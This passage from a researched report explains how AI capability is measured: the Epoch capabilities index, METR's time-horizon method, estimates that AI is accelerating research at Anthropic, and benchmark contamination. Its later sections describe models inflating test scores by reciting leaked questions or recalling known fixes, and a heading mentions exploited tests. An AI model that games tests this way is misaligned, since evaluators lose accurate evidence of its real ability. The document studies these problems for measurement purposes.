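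Models with the same index value can score very differently on a particular test. Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without extended reasoning, both had an index value of 138.07, but Grok scored 56% on OTIS Mock AIME and Claude scored 36%. Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both had values of about 114, but Falcon scored 54% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 84%. Mathematics scores are therefore more useful than the index for choosing a model for mathematics.

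### Strengths that one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

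Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted mix of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second mix that accounts for the most of what is left. Two mixes accounted for most of the variation, and the first was close to the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models that were high on it were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were. Vision is therefore one of the abilities the index represents least well, and a model could rise on the index by getting better at coding without getting better at reading images.

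Comparisons with people cause a more serious problem. Since every slope is positive, the equation implies that whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every test. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do about as well as chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the reverse. No values of C, D and α can produce both results, so a single capability scale can't describe both people and models.

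In 2026 researchers extended the index to four axes and added scores from groups of people, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. Each test-taker in this version has four abilities, and each test gives every ability its own weight. The expected score depends on

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d,

where the θs are the abilities, the a's are the test's weights and d is its difficulty. The S-shaped curve then converts the result into a score, starting from what guessing would get. Because the terms add up, a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

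The researchers named each axis after the tests that depended on it most. These are the results for the best models at the end of August 2026:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group, including committees of experts |
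| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including freelance projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly saturated | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

The science result is due in large part to how widely models can recall facts. On one set of chemistry questions, experts averaged 43% and the best model scored 81%, but few chemists need to answer questions from every area of chemistry.

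The four axes are also less certain than they look in the table. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test. When they repeated the calculation without further assumptions, they got different sets of axes. They got a stable set by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new models in a series usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The extension predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. This is good evidence for more than one dimension, but it doesn't show that language models have exactly four abilities, or these four.

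### Separating ability from size

The arithmetic and translation example showed how the effect of model size can look like a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, argues that existing methods don't deal with this properly. Psychologists' factor models leave size out, so the main ability they find in language models largely reflects size. Observational scaling laws, a rival method from computer science, summarize the scores on many tests in a few numbers and use those to predict other scores. This method leaves out measurement error, so the peculiarities of particular tests affect the estimates of ability.

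Kearns combines the two in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model, where size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence test scores, and each score can contain some error. In the earlier example, this model would estimate how much of each skill comes from s and treat a and b as real differences between models. Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for models that anyone can download. The dominant factor disappeared when size was accounted for separately. The structured model also did better than the factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity.

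This result concerns one collection of tests and models, and the Epoch index also reflects how developers train a model, not just its size. Falcon-180B has about 25 times as many parameters, or adjustable weights, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which came out a year later, but the two have nearly the same index value. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods have reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability about sixfold a year, though this figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no reduction to a factor of 50. Separating the effects of size and method matters little for knowing what AI can do, but it is necessary for knowing whether skill at one task brings skill at another.

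### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

A measure of general ability should predict scores that weren't used to build it. Matching the scores that were used is weaker evidence, because the equation has one adjustable value for each model and two for each test, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate about 250 values from 1,324 scores. The equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on tests with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

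Ho and colleagues also checked the index against the time horizon, a measure they had left out of it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They fitted a line relating the two measures for about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both results, and a close fit is easy to get with so few. The time horizon tests are mostly software tasks, so this result is some evidence that the index generalizes across reasoning and programming, but little evidence that it extends to images or conversation.

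Kearns tested predictions on tasks not used for fitting. The structured model's estimates of ability predicted scores on these tasks more accurately than the scaling-law method did. This is evidence that measurement error matters, since a method that counts a test's quirks as ability will predict less accurately when the test changes.

None of these methods can predict how models will do on a new kind of task from their index values alone. The equation also needs the task's difficulty and slope, which researchers can estimate only after testing several models on the task. A hospital could run a few models on its own scans and use the results to estimate how others would do. Estimates for new tests are also less reliable when no model does well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

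### Whether the points are equal steps

Claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as ten points, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. These rises count as equal because Epoch AI assumes a particular S-shaped curve, not because the data show equal gains in ability. Another curve might fit about as well but space the models differently. Critics have long made the same objection to IQ, where nobody has shown that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145. A different curve would hardly change the rankings, but the choice matters much more for a claim that progress has doubled in speed.

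Near the top of a test, small changes in score also have large effects on the capability estimate. With the same slope, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.8 points of capability, and going from 95% to 97% corresponds to 5.3. A few wrong entries in the answer key can therefore change the estimate a lot when scores are high.

The choice of tests can also distort the index. Since 2024, researchers have written many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers were also training their models to improve at. Critics of the index argue that this may have tilted it toward what new models do best, so that their scores rose faster without their overall ability improving faster. The newer tests do have steeper slopes on average, as we would expect if the critics are right. Their explanation is hard to rule out, because a real acceleration in reasoning ability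 could have happened at the same time.

### Looking for faster progress

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect an acceleration by simulating data in which capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where growth had not accelerated, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If real accelerations occurred in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught them all, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

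On real data, the method found that progress sped up in April 2024. The best models went from gaining 0.35 units a year on the original scale to gaining 0.69, which is 1.95 times as fast and just under the researchers' threshold of 2. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, spread a few months later and probably account for much of the faster growth that followed. The mix of benchmarks was also shifting toward reasoning around the time of the change.

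METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which includes models it has not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on this version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

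The estimate depends on which models METR counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out another reading of the public data, in which there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and the pace was otherwise unchanged. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap: the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, part of the 1.9 reflects a starting point that was too low.

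METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It based this on interviews and internal data as well as the index, and outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The report adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The evaluators saw the removed evidence, which is a reason to give their judgement more weight than the public index data would justify, but readers can't tell how much more.

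An earlier Anthropic disclosure left out detail that was in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. The difference matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when automated research has become risky. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

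The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's role. Most people will have seen a simpler version of the finding, such as the report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability.

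## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

On the Epoch index, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few people could guess from that what either model can do. METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR's chart of these horizons has been widely influential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) mentions that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

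### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples as a guide, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, making a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

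METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no such times.

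Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it run code and use other tools. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, the model had to match a level typical of the human attempts. Finally, they fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index, and t is the task's length. Fitting the formula gives h, which is the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch index estimates a test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it, whereas this formula relies on the assumption that difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human takes.

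If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, its chance of success is 50% on a one-hour task, σ(0.6) or 65% on a half-hour task, and σ(−0.6) or 35% on a two-hour task. On an eight-hour task, three doublings above the horizon, it is 14%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 0.8. Since σ(1.39) = 0.8, that task is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes.

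### What a 27-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon therefore doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. A long list of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

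By definition, a model also fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so no one could rely on it for tasks of that length. The models in the original study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.5 to 7 hours. METR has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

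When a model fails a task, having it try again often doesn't help. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

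The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, while most employees already know the project they are working on. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore can't do half of all jobs that take someone 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues compared newcomers with insiders on a few repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

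### From one hour to 27 hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In March 2025, METR estimated that the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across the models in between, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and measured some of the models again. These are their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

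| Model | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimated times for the rest.

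Models soon outgrew this collection as well. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of around 12 hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a collection contains so few tasks that are too hard for a model, the results barely constrain the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

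The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new and much longer tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A rough check gives a slower rate, with a doubling time of about 4.2 months instead of 3.6. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, doublings, and March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months. Horizons grow about sevenfold a year at this rate, compared with about tenfold at 3.6 months per doubling.

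The two rates differ partly because the rough check uses only the first and last models, while METR fits a line through many. An error in either endpoint therefore directly changes the estimate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the confidence interval on the January tasks runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 32 minutes gives 3.5 months per doubling, and starting from 106 gives 5.1. The estimate also depends on the dates used, and METR plots each model by its release date, not the date its results were published. If the 27-hour model came out 18 months after the first one, the estimate would be 3.8 months. The two endpoints also come from different sets of tasks, which the January revision showed can change the trend.

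The 3.6-month figure doesn't by itself show that progress sped up during 2026. METR's January estimates were already 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024.

### How robust the trend is

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time will hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

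METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals. If it did, the long tasks would be rated too short compared with the others, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

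Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether doubling the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. METR assumes a straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty, but they estimated its shape from the data. On the 228 tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's line did.

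Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result, it looked almost identical to METR's chart. The steady improvement seems real, at least on these tasks, but the labels in minutes and hours are less certain. They add that difficulty might flatten out or rise sharply again among longer tasks, so going from 5 hours to 27 may not be the same increase in difficulty as going from 1 hour to 5.

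Outside software, the time people need for a task can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study in which METR applied its method to questions about videos and found only a weak relation between how long people took and whether models succeeded. Another team found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon is therefore weak evidence of how well a model interprets images, and even one calculated for such work might not mean much.

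### Tasks that need judgement

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program could score every task in METR's original collection, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers can do this easily for code and mathematics, but not for choosing a research question, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Progress measured on tasks that a program can score could therefore be faster than progress on other work.

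METR has been adding tasks that test this. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September (METR, 2026), included open-ended research with a written report and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results, citing MIT Technology Review. It also reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

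These results are harder to interpret than a horizon. A count of zero useful designs doesn't show whether this year's models came closer than last year's, and people may disagree about which philosophical arguments are good. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models are therefore weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding and optimisation, but there is no sign that progress has stopped on either.

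The gap affects what METR concludes from its own measurements. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### Horizons on companies' own work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that horizons are far shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI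 and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam obtained the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, so it is not a METR measurement. It is close to METR's 27 hours, but METR's figure is for 50% success rather than 80%. If the best model's 80% horizon is about 4.5 to 7 hours, as the older ratio suggests, it is roughly 20 to 45 times as long as the internal figures. The ratios of 133 and 177 then look much too high, while the 33 and 41 that Naam found by comparing the same models fit fairly well.

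OpenAI's own results confirm a large gap. Naam's figure for the company comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which examines how coding agents affect the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same data that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. METR's curve, with a horizon of 27 hours and a β of 0.6, predicts that a model would complete about 87% of three-hour tasks.

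The 46% also suggests that OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% success is around two and a half hours, if the figures describe the same kind of work. METR's 27 hours is then a little over ten times as long, a much smaller gap than at 80%. The gap grows with the success rate because internal tasks can fail for reasons that have little to do with length. For example, an agent may lack access to a file, or the person who made the request may not have explained it well. If one task in ten is impossible for such reasons, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the earlier example of a one-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 5. If one task in five were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

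An agent's success depends on the type of task as well as its length. Agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A single time horizon measured inside a company therefore depends heavily on which tasks its researchers give the agents.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR uses newcomers' times, while OpenAI tends to describe tasks by how long they would take researchers like its own. If OpenAI's internal horizon is in insiders' time, 12 minutes could correspond to between 1 and 3.6 hours for a contractor, at the ratios Kwa and colleagues found. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. However, those ratios come from a handful of repairs to METR's software, so the difference could be large, but we can't tell from them how large it is at OpenAI.

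Claims about much longer tasks are compatible with these figures. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of the intern doesn't include a success rate. An agent that sometimes finishes a clearly specified three-day task can still fail too often on short, vaguely specified ones to have a long 80% horizon. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly.

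METR had warned of such a gap from the start. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, particularly when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they needed. METR later found that success also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and a 40-fold gap is well within that range.

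The main disagreement is about how fast the horizon is growing. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. Differences in who timed the tasks can't explain this, because they would multiply every horizon by the same number, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues, on the other hand, found that models had improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks. But a program could score even the messier tasks, so this is weak evidence about ordinary research.

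Naam's evidence covers only four months, and the work may have changed in that time. OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If tasks of a given length became harder as the agents improved, the internal horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' ability. A company could check this by saving a sample of its past tasks, including badly specified ones, and giving it to each new model.

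## Scores inflated by leaked questions, faulty answers and exploited tests

A company's saved tasks, or a public benchmark that stays in use for years, can compare successive models fairly only if no model has learned the answers in training. Scores can also mislead when the answer key is wrong or when a model passes without doing the task.

### How test questions get into training data

The web pages in language models' training data include published benchmarks and discussions of them. Most developers try to filter out these pages. One common filter removes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test question, which catches copied questions but not reworded ones.

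In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for reworded test questions. One problem in MBPP, a test of writing short programs, asks for a function that turns nested lists into a single list. The training data contained a different function that did the same job. They found equivalents like this for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. The data also contained word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

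Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who learned it from a textbook would not be cheating. Practice on such equivalents makes a score misleading if it raises the score without improving a general skill. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. With only 4 reworded questions in every 10,000 training items, a more realistic rate, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned how to do MuSR and little else. However, Olmo 3 did barely better than chance on the detective stories, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

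Exact copies of test questions in training data can have a large effect on small models' scores. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained models on data containing known numbers of copies of a mathematics test. They estimated that a model trained with one copy could do better than a model trained with no copies and unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the size of the effect may be different in those models.

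### A new test of school mathematics

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

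Models could score lower on GSM1k simply because its problems were harder than GSM8K's, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets. People trying to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

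Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well as on the old problems. At an accuracy of 80%, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points between tests of this size, so the largest drops were real, but a small drop in a single model could be due to chance. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

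Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the relationship was loose, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the wording a fairly low probability. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

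### GSM-Symbolic and the argument about reasoning

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran a similar experiment and drew a much broader conclusion, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. In a second test, they added irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% on such problems.

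A simpler explanation for the first result is that the new versions had larger numbers. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* looked at a template about a box of toys, which allowed only 100 to 500 toys where the original problem had 62. The larger numbers alone would lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the sums right by 4.5 points, from 86.6% to 82.1%. That is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test, although the calculation covers only one template. The same change would lower Llama 3 8B's chance by less than a point.

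Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers overall, and after accounting for this, the change remained significant in only four models. With only 100 original problems, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, so the other 12 models may also have got slightly worse. The fact that most models scored lower is also weak evidence of a real drop, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would appear to get worse.

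Apple's more striking result came from questions with irrelevant details added, but it did not release those questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on them. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added detail was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 questions. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so better models can't explain the change, and the wording of the questions must account for much of it.

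But the models may still be partly at fault. GPT-5.5 is a language model too, and if language models share a blind spot, GPT-5.5 may have discarded the questions that expose it. A second model judged the same questions and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, but the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that a model may reasonably leave out unusually small fruit, since the questioner must have mentioned their size for a reason, though most people would still count a small kiwi. The safest conclusion is that Apple's results didn't show an inability to reason, and that carelessly written questions can produce a drop as large as the one that made the study famous.

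### Signs of leaks in current models

School mathematics problems are now too easy to distinguish between leading models, and recent studies of contamination have concentrated on programming. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix 500 real bugs reported in open-source software projects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. For four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of tasks solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

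To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues disguised tasks from after the models' release. Success rates stayed about the same, although the models took more steps. The drop on the older tasks therefore came mostly from the loss of familiar details. Some of that familiarity came from memory of the test itself, since each model could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks before seeing any code. The rest may come from ordinary knowledge of well-known software, which would also help a programmer who works on it.

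Some models can recite most of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have had only the first stage of training. After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test with their answers, and even reproduced the original's misspelling of "example". It recited 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

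Much like B-Clean, the filter for image tests, that penalty removes credit even for questions that ERNIE could have answered without having seen them, so the fall in score doesn't show how much the leak helped. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, and it got about 86% of those right. If those questions were new to the model, the leak raised its score by about 5 points, not 74. They may not have been new, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it. A model's ability to recite a test proves that the test leaked, but measuring how much the leak helped requires fresh questions.

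A model can also remember an answer but fail to use it. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole programs whose originals are public. On 30 of 186 tasks, more than half of Claude Fable 5's code matched the original in runs of 12 symbols or words, but programs that closely matched the original did not always work.

### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in an answer key, such as ImageNet's wrong labels, lower the highest score a model can get without learning those errors. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers 98% of the questions correctly will score about 93%, and about five of its seven apparent mistakes will be errors in the key. A score of 97% would suggest that a model had learned the key's errors, because it could hardly score above 95% otherwise.

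Programming tests have a similar problem, because a program grades each solution by running hidden checks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers had screened the tasks for faults. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In February it published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and stopped reporting scores on the test.

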